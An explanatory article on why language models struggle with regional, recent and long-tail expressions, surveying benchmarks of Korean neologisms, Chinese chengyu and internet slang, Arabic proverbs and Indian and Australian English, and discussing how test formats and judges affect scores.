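# Why language models miss regional and recent expressions: long-tail cultural knowledge and uneven training text

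## What does it mean for a language model to know an expression?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers train them on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and nearly all of a model's information about words and customs comes from that text. Web text covers some places, groups and periods far better than others. A model may therefore handle a common English idiom well but get a word wrong if it is ordinary in Chennai, or if teenagers took it up a few months ago.

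The idiom "to spill the beans" means to reveal a secret, which the words themselves don't suggest. A model hardly needs to infer the meaning from them, though, because novels, newspapers, dictionaries and lists for learners of English use or explain the phrase so often that almost any large collection of English text contains it many times.

In Indian English, "prepone" means to move an event to an earlier time. *Far Out* (Dilsiz, Srirag and Joshi, 2026), a study of slang in Australian and Indian English, uses it as an example of vocabulary that belongs to one variety of the language. To explain the word, a model needs Indian newspapers or forum posts in its training text, or at least a dictionary entry. Even a large amount of text from London or Chicago would add little, although anyone who knows "postpone" can make a decent guess from the word's form.

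"Mogging" offers no such clue. It is slang for outshining someone, and Collins Dictionary made it word of the year in November 2026 after its use rose by 210% that year, according to the Associated Press story *Collins Dictionary chooses 'mogging' as its 2026 word of the year* (2026). A developer who stopped collecting text in 2025 would have captured only the earlier, less frequent uses and missed the news stories that explained the word to outsiders.

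### How words get into a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes the process at the heart of modern AI as training a predictor on a very large body of data (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The text used for pretraining is called the corpus. The program takes a passage from the corpus, assigns a probability to every possible next piece (a word or part of a word), and compares this forecast with the actual next piece. It then slightly changes its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, to make the correct piece more probable. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. The seven models in *Far Out* have between 110 million and 8 billion, which is small by current standards.

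A language model learns an expression by adjusting its parameters to predict text, without storing a definition. Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "He spilled the beans to a reporter, and by morning the whole town knew." A model can predict "knew" more easily if its parameters already connect "spilled the beans" with telling and finding out. Each such passage adjusts the parameters slightly, and many of them together build up that connection, which the model can later use to explain the phrase when a user asks. The fewer such passages the corpus contains, the weaker the connection.

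Developers usually then train the model as an assistant, fix its parameters and release it. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, the model saw no new training text. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026), a test of Korean neologisms (newly coined words, or old words with new meanings), lists the cutoff and release dates of its models where developers publish them. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a cutoff of September 2024, and GPT-5.6 sol in July 2026 with a cutoff of February 2026. The gap between cutoff and release ranges from two months for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to eighteen for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model's knowledge of a subject may become sparse before the stated cutoff, at a point researchers call its effective cutoff.

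### Recall and contextual inference

Recall means answering from what the model learned in training, without a web search or explanatory context. Contextual inference means working out an unknown expression from the sentence around it. People do both. A user who sees a correct answer from a model usually cannot tell whether it came from recall or inference.

How much a reader can infer about an unfamiliar expression depends on the sentence. From "The manager leaves at noon, so we preponed the meeting from two o'clock to ten", a reader who has never met the word can tell that the meeting moved earlier, and why. "They preponed the meeting" offers almost no clue, since the organisers might have cancelled the meeting, moved it or recorded it. Many real sentences fall between the two. In one of the Australian examples in *Far Out*, a speaker exclaims "far out" at the price of a concert ticket.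 A reader could infer the speaker's surprise, but not that Australians also use the phrase to call something excellent.

The Korean test measures both abilities on the same words. Kim and colleagues asked each model for a one-sentence definition, first from the word alone and then with one real sentence that used it. Of 53 words that first appeared after its cutoff, GPT-5.6 sol defined 23% exactly from the word alone and 42% with the sentence. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 11% to 42% on 55 words. The sentence helped both models a great deal, but they still did not define more than half of the words exactly. This is roughly what one would expect, since the sentences were not written to teach vocabulary.

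Two things may explain the 23%, even though the words are newer than the model's training text. Some of the words may have circulated before the first use that Kim and colleagues could find, and the meaning of others can be guessed from their parts. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), another Korean test, cites *danmato*, which joins *dalda* ("sweet") to "tomato". A reader with good Korean may well understand it at first sight. A similar English word is "slopaganda", which Oxford University Press chose in *Oxford Word of the Year 2026* (2026). It blends "slop" with "propaganda" and means low-quality propaganda that people make with generative AI and spread online.

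This kind of decoding can also go badly wrong. "Friendslop", another entry on the Collins list, looks like an insult but names a type of low-budget independent video game that friends play together. In Korean, *naesegabul* shortens a whole phrase, but models misread it as *naese* ("the next life") plus *gabul* ("an advance on wages"). Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to splitting the word in a plausible way that gives the wrong meaning. Such answers can sound as confident as correct ones.

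### Definition tests and choice tests

Researchers mostly measure this knowledge with one of two formats. In a definition test, the model gets an expression and must state its meaning. In a choice test, it must pick the right answer from a few options.

The definition test is the harder of the two and closer to what a user wants, because the model is given only the expression and can rarely guess the meaning by luck. The answers are hard to grade, since two correct definitions may share no words. Researchers therefore have a second language model, the judge, compare each answer with a reference definition, and they check a sample of its grades against a human's.

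These tests use different scoring rules. Kim and colleagues have the judge sort answers into exact, partial and wrong, and count only the exact ones. *CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a test of 4,759 Chinese internet expressions, marks answers only as right or wrong. Lee and colleagues use a ten-point scale that also rewards fluency and factual accuracy. Scores from different tests therefore can't be compared directly. The judges are also more reliable on some answers than others. In *KoAGE*, the judge agreed with a human rater on 91% of the definitions that models gave from the word alone, but on only 72% of those they gave when they also had a sentence containing it. *KoAGE* also counts "don't know" as wrong, so a low score doesn't show how often a model admitted ignorance and how often it gave a confident wrong answer, although only the wrong answers would mislead a user.

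Choice tests avoid the judge altogether. A program can check whether the model picked option three. In exchange, a model can score without knowing anything. With four options and one right answer, blind guessing succeeds one time in four on average, so the scale really starts at 25%. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is

s = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (4s − 1)/3.

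A score of 25% then corresponds to no knowledge, and 49% to a corrected score of about 32%. The seven small models in *Far Out* averaged 49% when they had to fill a blank with one of four slang phrases. Even the corrected score probably overstates their knowledge, because models seldom guess completely at random. A model that can rule out two of the four options has a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

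Scores from guessing also vary from one run to the next. On a four-option test of 192 questions, they will usually fall between 19% and 31%. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), scored 23% on the 192 questions in *CNeo-Bench* about Chinese phrases that people shorten to initials, which is within the range expected from guessing.

The wrong options matter as much as the number of options. In *Far Out* the three wrong options were random slang phrases from the same variety of English. Kim and colleagues made theirs harder, using a neologism formed in the same way, a rejected candidate from their word collection, and a near-synonym that clashes with the sentence. Models still picked the right word 85.9% of the time for neologisms they had failed to define. They presumably did so partly by eliminating the three that did not fit, and Kim and colleagues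 rightly treat picking the right word as weaker evidence of knowledge than defining it.

*CNeo-Bench* also reports a wide gap between the two formats for old words with new meanings. Qwen3-4B defined 28% of them correctly but scored 87% on the corresponding multiple-choice test, in which the model must pick, from four sentences containing the same word, the one that uses the new meaning. The other three use the ordinary meaning, so a model may be able to answer correctly by finding the sentence that differs from the rest, without knowing what the new meaning is.

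*Far Out* also shows the opposite distortion. When Dilsiz and colleagues removed the answer options and asked for the missing phrase, accuracy fell to between 2% and 4%. But "wow" or "good grief" could fill a blank before a complaint about ticket prices as naturally as "far out", and only an exact match counted. Native speakers reviewed 120 of one model's worst answers and found that many kept the tone or the topic but lost the regional word. Such a test measures whether a model would choose the local expression unprompted, not whether it understands it.

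Kawasaki (2026), in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, asked models yes-or-no questions about whether people in a given country typically use a given word. The two answers were correct equally often, so guessing would score about 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 50.6%, but it answered yes in only 1.5% of the cases where yes was correct, so its score reflects a tendency to answer no at least as much as any ignorance of Spanish.

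Kawasaki's other format lists every word for a thing and asks the model to select all those that speakers in one country would use. For "car" the list has six entries, and Spain mainly uses one of them, *coche*. Suppose a model selects *coche* and *auto*. The overlap score, J, is the number of words that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in either, so here it is 1/2. Two random picks from six would include *coche* one time in three, for an average score of about 0.17. Kawasaki estimates this chance score with an approximate formula, which gives 0.125 here, and subtracts it:

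adjusted J = (J − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.5 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) ≈ 0.43.

On this scale, zero means no better than chance and one means a perfect match. The best of the ten models tested, GPT-4o, averaged 0.346. These questions also test knowledge of regional usage, which a definition test leaves out. Any decent model can say that *carro* means "car", but a translator or a customer-service bot also needs to know that much of Latin America says *carro* where Spain says *coche*.

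### Old and local, or new and brief

In web text, a few words and facts appear constantly, while most appear rarely. The long tail consists of the many items that each appear rarely in a corpus. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the research, includes languages, dialects, local customs, specialist knowledge and recent events in the long tail.

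Much of the vernacular is also in the long tail. The vernacular is the everyday language of a place or group, including its slang, dialect words and online expressions. A word that millions of people use daily can still be rare in training text if they use it mostly in speech or private messages, which leave few traces on the public web.

A common expression can have a meaning that rarely appears in training text. *CNeo-Bench* includes the Chinese expression for "fish farming", which people now also use for keeping several romantic prospects at once. A corpus may contain many pages about actual fish farming, which would make a model more likely to misread the newer sense.

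Expressions end up in the long tail for different reasons. Indian English speakers have used "prepone" for decades. If a corpus has few examples, the cause is whose writing gets onto the web, into the collection and past the developers' selection. A later cutoff alone does not fix this, because it adds more text with the same imbalance. For "slopaganda", the cause is timing. Oxford University Press traces its current sense to 2025, and *Oxford Word of the Year 2026*, a Newsweek article (Hardiman, 2026), reports a rise of more than 1,300% in its relative frequency within a year. GPT-5's cutoff is September 2024, so it cannot recall that sense however much text its developers gathered. A newer model can, but fashionable words often fade, and users may have dropped one by the time a model has learned it.

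The two causes can also act together, as with new slang from a single city. Separating them requires words with known dates, and *KoNeoBench* offers some evidence. Its 1,785 Korean neologisms come from online news since 2020, and most of the nine models that Lee and colleagues tested were released between 2024 and 2026, when much of that vocabulary was already in print. Average scores on most tasks were still around 30 to 50 out of 100. Lee and colleagues conclude that the cutoff cannot be the only explanation and suggest that the words may be too rare.

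## How well do models know established idioms and proverbs?

A low score on slang is hard to interpret without knowing how models do on expressions that have been in print for generations. Chinese is a convenient place to start because it has thousands of chengyu, fixed idioms that usually have four characters. *Yi ru fan zhang*, literally "as easy as turning over one's hand", means "very easy" and paraphrases two passages in the *Mencius*, a Confucian classic. *Wang yang bu lao*, "to mend the fence after losing the sheep", means that it is not too late to put something right. A reader might guess the first meaning from the literal words, but the second is harder to guess. The English saying about locking the stable door after the horse has bolted uses nearly the same image to mean that it is too late.

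Chengyu appear often in dictionaries, schoolbooks and literature, and a model can learn something different from each. Dictionaries pair each phrase with its meaning, while exam papers and revision websites show correct uses next to typical mistakes. Novels and newspapers show chengyu in running text, where writers like them because they are compact and sound educated. Since the wording hardly ever changes, all these occurrences strengthen the same association between a phrase and its meaning.

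*Chengyu-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started with the 31,648 idioms in the Xinhua Dictionary and kept 7,208 common ones. In the frequency list it used, an idiom appears in 1,276 online documents on average, and the rarest appears in 21. The idioms in the final test average 5,650. These counts don't come from any model's training corpus, but a phrase found in thousands of documents is well outside the long tail.

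### Eight models on Chinese idioms

*Chengyu-Bench* appeared in June 2025 and has 2,937 questions about 1,765 chengyu. In the easiest task, a model must label an idiom as positive or negative. The literal wording can mislead, as with *hao wei ren shi*, "fond of acting as a teacher to others", which is a criticism. In the next task, the model judges whether an idiom fits the sentence it appears in. One sentence wrongly describes the products at a trade fair as *hao ru yan hai*, "as vast as a sea of smoke", an idiom that applies only to books and documents. For the hardest task, Fu and colleagues removed an idiom from a long passage and asked the model for five ranked candidates, without offering any options.

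They also ran the models on ChID, a 2019 test with 729,000 blanks in passages from news, novels and essays. The model fills each blank by choosing an idiom from a short list, and random guessing would score about 14%.

| Model (accuracy in %, June 2025) | Positive or negative | Fits its sentence | Missing idiom, first guess | Missing idiom, five guesses | ChID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 74 | 40 | 61 | 76 |
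| DeepSeek-V3 | 97 | 75 | 34 | 49 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98 | 83 | 27 | 42 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96 | 57 | 25 | 37 | 66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95 | 62 | 24 | 42 | 64 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97 | 66 | 24 | 39 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 71 | 18 | 32 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95 | 55 | 15 | 31 | 56 |

Every model can tell whether an idiom expresses praise or blame, although Fu and colleagues made this task easier by discarding neutral idioms. Models do worse at judging whether an idiom fits a sentence. This task has only two possible answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored barely above chance. DeepSeek-R1, the best model, scored 83%, which falls to about 67% after correcting for guessing (k = 2s − 1, where s is the raw score and k the corrected one). Many of the sentences that misuse idioms come from exam materials that train Chinese students to spot such errors, which Fu and colleagues say people make very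 often. An educated native speaker would presumably make some mistakes on this task too, but the results include no human score.

The missing-idiom results need the most caution, even though they look like the clearest failure. As in the *Far Out* test without answer options, only the original wording counts as correct, and allowing five guesses only partly makes up for this. It is more revealing that a third of the phrases GPT-4.1 suggested, and a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, are not in the Xinhua Dictionary.

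Fu and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort DeepSeek-R1's errors on the fit task by cause, based on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. In 57% of the errors, DeepSeek-R1 had misunderstood the idiom itself. That is about 55 of 572 questions, so even the strongest model in this task got the basic meaning wrong roughly one time in ten.

### Picking the meaning from a list

Models do much better when they only have to recognise what an idiom means. In *Memorization or Reasoning?*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) collected 64,660 idioms in six languages in a dataset called MIDAS and gave models five possible meanings for each. A model had to choose the right meaning three times, with its position changed each time, so guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 scored 96% in Chinese but 56% in Korean. GPT-4o scored 91% in both Chinese and English, but about 72% in Korean, Arabic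 and Turkish.

Newer models get nearly perfect scores on idioms in the best-covered languages. For *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi et al., 2026), native speakers collected idioms in 18 languages and dialects. Given an idiom without context and four possible meanings, GPT-5.2 chose correctly 98% of the time in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99%. In twelve languages and dialects with little text online, including Yoruba, Tamil and Moroccan Arabic, they scored 84% and 92% respectively. Small open-weight models did far worse. Qwen3-4B scored 50% in the first group and about the same as chance in the second.

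### Proverbs and idioms in English and Arabic

*Beyond Understanding* (Attia, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) compared how 22 models, from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 down to systems with about 7 billion parameters, handled 394 English proverbs, 198 Arabic proverbs from 20 regional varieties, and 325 Egyptian Arabic idioms. One Egyptian proverb in the paper warns against selling water in the village of the water-sellers, meaning that one shouldn't try to outsmart experts. Water-sellers in Egypt used to live together, so a newcomer selling water there would find no customers.

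Each model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect explanation of each expression. On average, the models chose correctly for 91% of the English proverbs, 87% of the Arabic proverbs and 76% of the Egyptian idioms. After correction for guessing, the scores are about 82%, 73% and 53%, a much steeper drop from English proverbs to Egyptian idioms.

Factors besides exposure may contribute to that order. The English proverbs average 6.5 words, the Arabic proverbs 5.2 and the idioms 2.8, and longer expressions give a model more to reason from. The idioms also come from a book published in 1949, so some may puzzle younger Egyptians too.

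A completion task gives more direct evidence about exposure. Attia and colleagues removed the last word of each proverb and asked the models to supply it. The models completed 75% of the English proverbs and 11% of the Arabic ones. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in both languages, completed 94% of the English proverbs but only 36% of the Arabic ones.

The order of difficulty holds on average but not for every model. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right explanation for 93% of the English proverbs, 98% of the Arabic ones and 97% of the Egyptian idioms. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, did so for 86%, 61% and 52%. The weaker models therefore account for most of the drop, and for the strongest ones, choosing between two explanations is probably too easy to reveal any order of difficulty.

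### Recalling the meaning or using the phrase

Language models can be better at recognizing an idiom's meaning than at using the idiom. Attia and colleagues tested both skills on 150 of the more familiar Egyptian idioms. The models had to choose the correct explanation of an idiom and fill a blank in an Egyptian Arabic sentence with one of two idioms. They averaged 79% on the explanations and 64% on the blanks, or 57% and 29% after correction for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95% and 85%. The average for explanations rose to 89% when the models first saw the idiom in a sentence.

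The two tasks measure different abilities, but they also differ in how their wrong answers were made. GPT-4.1 wrote the wrong explanations, while a native speaker chose a real, plausible idiom as the wrong answer for each blank. A model filling the blank must therefore know something about both idioms, and that alone would lower its score. But choosing among similar expressions is a large part of using them, so the gap seems real even if its size depends on the design of the tasks.

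Models also show weaker knowledge when they have to explain an idiom themselves than when they choose between two explanations. On the full set of Egyptian idioms, GPT-4o chose the right explanation 94% of the time. When it wrote its own explanations, they received an average score of 2.9 out of 5 from a judge model, where 3 means partial understanding with some inaccuracies. The average score across all 22 models was 2.2. A human who rated a sample of 220 explanations gave slightly lower scores than the judge model.

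Models also often misjudge the tone of idioms. Three Egyptian annotators labelled 150 idioms as positive, negative or neutral, and all agreed on 104. On those 104, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, matching the annotators 86% of the time, while the average model matched them 50% of the time. The scores above 95% in *Chengyu-Bench* come from a choice between only two labels, so they do not show that models judge tone better in Chinese.

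A model can know what an idiom means without remembering its exact words. Kim, Shin and colleagues asked models for the last word of each idiom and treated a correct answer as a sign of memorisation. GPT-4o supplied it for 70% of the Chinese idioms and 26% of the Korean ones. It still picked the right meaning for 73% of the Korean idioms it could not complete, compared with 83% of those it could. Memorisation helps, but the model presumably also relies on the words themselves or on looser associations.

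Knowing an idiom well can lead a model to misread the phrase when it is meant literally, as when a cook really does spill the beans. Almheiri and colleagues wrote sentences and short dialogues that used idioms either figuratively or literally, and asked models what the phrase meant in each. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, GPT-5.2 was right 97% of the time when the use was figurative and 35% when it was literal. Some of the literal answer options fit their sentences poorly, especially in Japanese, so the 35% understates the model's ability. Still, on a sample of the Russian questions, native speakers scored 99% and the best proprietary model 65%.

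The strongest models can reliably explain Chinese and English idioms, a conclusion that MIDAS and the 18-language study support. Results from *Chengyu-Bench* and the Egyptian test suggest that models are less reliable at choosing the right idiom for a sentence. This may be because a model can learn a definition from one dictionary entry, but needs many examples to learn the limits on a phrase's use.

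### Comparing idioms with slang

Researchers have mostly tested old idioms and new slang in separate studies. Fu and colleagues left out internet idioms and chengyu whose meaning has recently changed. *CIBuzzBench* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a test of Chinese internet buzzwords, distinguishes its subject from "relatively fixed idiom comprehension". Zhao and colleagues tested only neologisms. When building *KoAGE*, Kim and colleagues removed candidates that already appeared in dictionaries or earlier text.

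DeepSeek-V3 scored 96% on the Chinese idioms in MIDAS and correctly defined 54% of the expressions in *CNeo-Bench*. This comparison is rough, and the 42-point gap probably overstates the difference in the model's knowledge, because the first score comes from a choice test and the second from a definition test. GPT-4o's results on Egyptian idioms suggest how much the test format can matter. MIDAS also counts slang as a kind of idiom, so its score is not only for old expressions.

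*Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (2025) reports that models translate idioms better in news than in web pages and social media posts. Slang appears mostly in informal text, so some of its difficulty may come from the setting rather than the age of the words. To separate these effects, a test would need to have the same models define old and new expressions, both alone and in a sentence, and score all the answers by the same rule.

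## How well do models know Chinese internet expressions?

Chinese internet expressions, unlike chengyu, appear mainly in volunteer wikis and in posts that use them. Since 2025, at least five research teams have tested language models on them. In the largest test, even the best model defined fewer expressions correctly than Chinese speakers who follow online slang did.

### How people build the expressions

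Most people type Chinese by entering pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, and picking characters from a list. Many internet expressions play with the links between letters, sounds and characters.

*Yyds* consists of the first letters of *yong yuan de shen*, "eternal god", and people use it for someone or something they consider the greatest. A reader has to work out the four syllables from their initials, which many other Chinese phrases share.

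886 means "goodbye." In Mandarin, the digits are read *ba ba liu*, which sounds roughly like *bai bai lo*, "bye-bye" with a casual particle at the end.

Writers can also swap characters for others that sound similar. The characters in 雨女无瓜 mean "rain", "woman", "without" and "melon", which make no sense together, but they are pronounced *yu nü wu gua*, which sounds like *yu ni wu guan*, "none of your business".

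Split-character expressions depend on the shapes of characters. The character 行 (*xing*, "okay") has 彳 on the left and 亍 on the right, so some people type 彳亍 instead. The particle 吧 splits into 口 and 巴, so 彳亍口巴 means 行吧, "okay then".

Other expressions are quotations, such as 没活了可以咬打火机 (roughly, "if you've run out of tricks, you can bite a lighter"), which comes from a viral livestream clip. People post it to mock someone who has nothing new to show. The words are ordinary, but a reader who hasn't seen the line before can't work out from them how it is used.

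Zhao and colleagues add four more types in *CNeo-Bench*: English initials such as ACG ("anime, comics, games"), new words such as *jianpan xia* ("keyboard warrior"), old words with new meanings, and borrowings from other languages. One borrowing, 逮虾户 (*dai xia hu*), imitates the sound of "déjà vu". It reached China through the Japanese anime *Initial D* and now accompanies scenes of fast driving.

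### Defining an expression without context

Zhao and colleagues began collecting the 4,759 expressions in *CNeo-Bench* (August 2026) by searching Google with templates such as "what does this meme mean". They found good definitions mainly on a few community sites. Moegirlpedia, a volunteer encyclopedia, supplied 29% of the final set, and a list of mainland slang on Wikiversity supplied 22%. The rest came from other websites and dictionaries. The team then searched for each expression on RedNote, a large Chinese social platform, and dropped 158 that returned fewer than five posts.

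Every expression in the test therefore had a definition on the open web by January 2026, when collection ended. This probably makes the test somewhat easier than a random sample of current slang. But five posts is a low threshold, and some of the expressions may be obscure even to frequent internet users.

Each of 18 models defined every expression, given only the expression itself. Qwen3-235B marked the definitions, and its marks matched the majority view of three people on 95% of 1,000 answers. Three native speakers who know internet slang also defined a sample of the expressions, and Qwen3-235B marked their definitions too.

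| Definitions marked correct (%, August 2026) | Expressions | People | Kimi-K2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinyin initials | 192 | 91 | 77 | 59 | 47 | 22 |
| English initials | 58 | 84 | 79 | 79 | 74 | 64 |
| Sound-alike characters | 377 | 94 | 71 | 60 | 49 | 26 |
| Digits read aloud | 29 | 83 | 72 | 72 | 45 | 34 |
| New words | 1,161 | 87 | 66 | 55 | 49 | 37 |
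| Old words, new meanings | 850 | 83 | 67 | 56 | 55 | 39 |
| Split characters | 23 | 96 | 83 | 70 | 22 | 17 |
| Quotations and set phrases | 1,667 | 78 | 68 | 54 | 53 | 38 |
| Foreign borrowings | 402 | 80 | 62 | 49 | 43 | 25 |
| All | 4,759 | 86 | 68 | 55 | 51 | 35 |

Kimi-K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did best with 67.74%. GPT-5.1 scored 50.89%. Small open-weight models did far worse, down to 5% for the smallest Llama model. Larger models do better within a family. Qwen3, for example, scored 23% at 4 billion parameters, 29% at 8 billion and 35% at 32 billion. Size explains much less across families. Gemma3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, scored 29%, about the same as the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

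The 86% average for people gives rare types of expression more weight than the models' average does, because the three speakers defined at most 100 expressions of each type. With the same mix of types as the full test, their answers would score about 83%, still about 15 points above Kimi-K2.5.

GPT-5.1 scored five points below Kimi-K2.5 on English initials, but the gap was much wider on pinyin initials (47.40% against 76.56%) and on split characters, where GPT-5.1 defined 5 of 23 and Kimi-K2.5 defined 19. GPT-5.1 also trailed by 12 to 19 points on new words, new meanings, quotations and borrowings, so its difficulties are not limited to initials and split characters.

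There were only 23 split characters, so the three-expression difference between Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 could easily be chance, though the gap to GPT-5.1 is too large to be chance. Zhao and colleagues also ran every model without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Decoding an expression like 886 involves such steps, so users who turn extended reasoning on may see better results.

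*CNeo-Bench* also doesn't list when each expression was coined, so its scores can't be used to distinguish expressions that are rare in a model's training data from those that appeared after the model's training cutoff.

### Knowing the meaning but not the source

The judge in *CNeo-Bench* can accept a definition that leaves out where an expression comes from. For example, a model may be marked correct for writing that *yyds* praises someone as the best, even if it doesn't know which four syllables the letters stand for. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a second test, in which the model had to write the original phrase behind expressions that use sound-alike characters, digits or split characters. For sound-alike characters and digits, the model also saw a sentence containing the expression.

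Models often failed to restore expressions to their original form even when they had defined them correctly. Among the sound-alike expressions that each model defined correctly, Kimi-K2.5 failed to restore 28%, DeepSeek-V3.2 24%, and Gemma3-27B 54%. On split characters, Kimi-K2.5 failed on 7 of 18 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 8 of 14.

In some errors, a model explained an expression correctly but then gave the wrong original phrase. Kimi-K2.5 explained that 石乐志 (*shi le zhi*) is a pun on a phrase with the same pronunciation that means "to have lost one's wits". Asked for that phrase, it wrote *shi zhi*, "dementia". DeepSeek-V3.2 explained that 666 comes from *liu*, a word for "slick", and then restored it as *niu niu niu*, which also expresses admiration but doesn't sound like "six six six" in Chinese.

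Zhao and colleagues suggest two reasons. People who use such expressions seldom include the source phrase, so a corpus contains many examples of what the expressions mean but few that link them to their sources. Texts in which a reader has to restore the source phrase are also rare, so a model explains the expression instead, which is a far more common task for it.

These percentages probably overstate the gap, because only exact matches counted. DeepSeek-V3.2 restored a pun on "the Qing is finished" as "the Qing dynasty is finished" and got no credit. Kimi-K2.5 failed on "v me 50", a request for 50 yuan over WeChat, because it wrote "WeChat" in full where the reference answer uses a shortened form. In both cases the model identified the original phrase but added a character. Zhao and colleagues call paraphrase the dominant error, but for sound-alike characters it made up only 38% of Kimi-K2.5's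 failures. In another 33% the model gave a phrase with a different meaning, and in 27% it copied the expression unchanged.

For the other six types, the second test was multiple choice, with four options. Every model did better overall on the second test than on the definitions, and the gap between Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.1 shrank from 17 points to 6 (82% against 76%). The format partly explains the change. GPT-5.1 defined 43% of the foreign borrowings correctly but chose the correct explanation of their origin 86% of the time.

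Some of the questions also have debatable answers. One describes a 62-year-old man who gets carried away building a giant snow monster, and the model must pick the phrase that fits. The expected answer is "men stay boys until they die", but another option, a line from a classical poem about an old man who acts with the wildness of youth, fits at least as well.

Models show the same weakness with origins on the earlier CHIME dataset. In *Are Large Language Models Chronically Online Surfers?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 1,458 Chinese memes from Geng Baike, a volunteer encyclopedia of memes, and kept only those that at least one of five frequent internet users recognised. They asked seven models, mostly from 2024, for each meme's meaning, origin and an example sentence. Three people rated each answer for 240 of the memes.

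Raters accepted 74% of the meanings DeepSeek-V3 gave but only 35% of the origins. The figures were 54% and 19% for GPT-4o, and 51% and 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When giving origins, models often named the wrong film or show, or wrote something as vague as "it comes from social media".

The two figures cover different sets of memes. The ratings for meaning cover every type, but most memes with a known origin are quotations, which are among the hardest to explain. Some of the drop therefore comes from harder material. The raters also agreed only moderately, so small differences between models mean little. Even so, the fall from 74% to 35% is too large for these factors to explain fully.

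### What a sentence or a definition adds

GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 all failed to define 1,058 of the expressions in *CNeo-Bench*, or 22%. Zhao and colleagues retested the three models on these expressions with one to three example sentences in the prompt. Depending on the model, they defined 37% to 50% of the expressions with one sentence and 53% to 67% with three.

The examples in these prompts were sentences that used the expression the model had to define, rather than the solved tasks researchers often include to show what kind of answer they want. The experiment therefore measures contextual inference. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models already had the knowledge and needed a context to bring it out. That may be true for some expressions, but the results don't establish it. The sentences were written by a language model that had been given the definition, and a reader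 who had never met the expression could also have worked out many of the meanings from them.

Real posts are less helpful. *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduces CHEER, a dataset of 1,127 Chinese buzzwords with 34,607 posts from RedNote and Weibo, about 31 for each word. One of the buzzwords is *wonang fei*, literally "gutlessness fee", which people use to complain that their pay does not make up for what they put into the job. One example post only asks what a gutlessness fee is, which gives a model no information about the meaning.

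GPT-4 rated the definitions from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's definitions averaged 2.05 when it had only the word and 2.50 when it also had the posts. The average rose to 3.04 with the study's best method, in which the model wrote separate definitions from six angles, such as the speaker's intention or the word's sound, and then merged them.

Because a buzzword's first appearance is hard to date, Huang and colleagues sorted the words for each model by whether it could already define them unaided. Adding the posts to a plain request barely changed GPT-4o's score on words it knew (3.11 without them, 3.14 with them), but raised its score on unknown words from 1.55 to 2.21. The six-angle method brought the known words to 3.75 and the unknown ones to 2.71, which left a gap of a full point even though the model had posts for both groups. Some unknown words may also be harder to infer, but the simplest explanation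 is that having a word in the training data still helps a great deal, even when the model is given dozens of examples.

In CHIME, Xie and colleagues removed a meme from a sentence and asked models to choose it from five options, four of them memes with similar meanings. DeepSeek-V3 chose correctly 81% of the time and GPT-4o 73%, while three people averaged 89% on a sample of the questions. When given the meaning of every option, both models rose to 90%, about the level people had reached without that help. Most of these two models' shortfall therefore came from not knowing what the memes meant.

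### Sentences in disguise

Some Chinese users go further and disguise whole sentences. In one style, called Chouxiang ("abstract"), a speaker may write "you" with a character that sounds similar, use a brain emoji for cleverness and add a ghost emoji for the word "ghost". The result means roughly "you're such a smart cookie". The style developed around a livestreaming site from about 2015. Viewers replaced insults with emoji and sound-alikes to get past automated censorship, but many people now use the style just for jokes.

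Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Capability Boundaries of LLMs in Mastering of Chinese Chouxiang Language*, collected 1,099 such texts in a test called Mouse. They gave 14 models six tasks, with these results for four of the strongest:

| Mouse (April 2026) | Doubao-Seed-1.8 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into standard Chinese (0 to 1) | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
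| Choose the right meaning (%) | 94 | 75 | 82 | 83 |
| Choose the text that fits a dialogue (%) | 78 | 53 | 56 | 67 |
| Recognise abusive texts (%) | 75 | 73 | 69 | 66 |
| Detect wordplay on sound, shape or meaning (%, chance = 50) | 55 | 53 | 56 | 54 |
| Name the writer's intent (%, chance = 12.5) | 32 | 26 | 28 | 26 |

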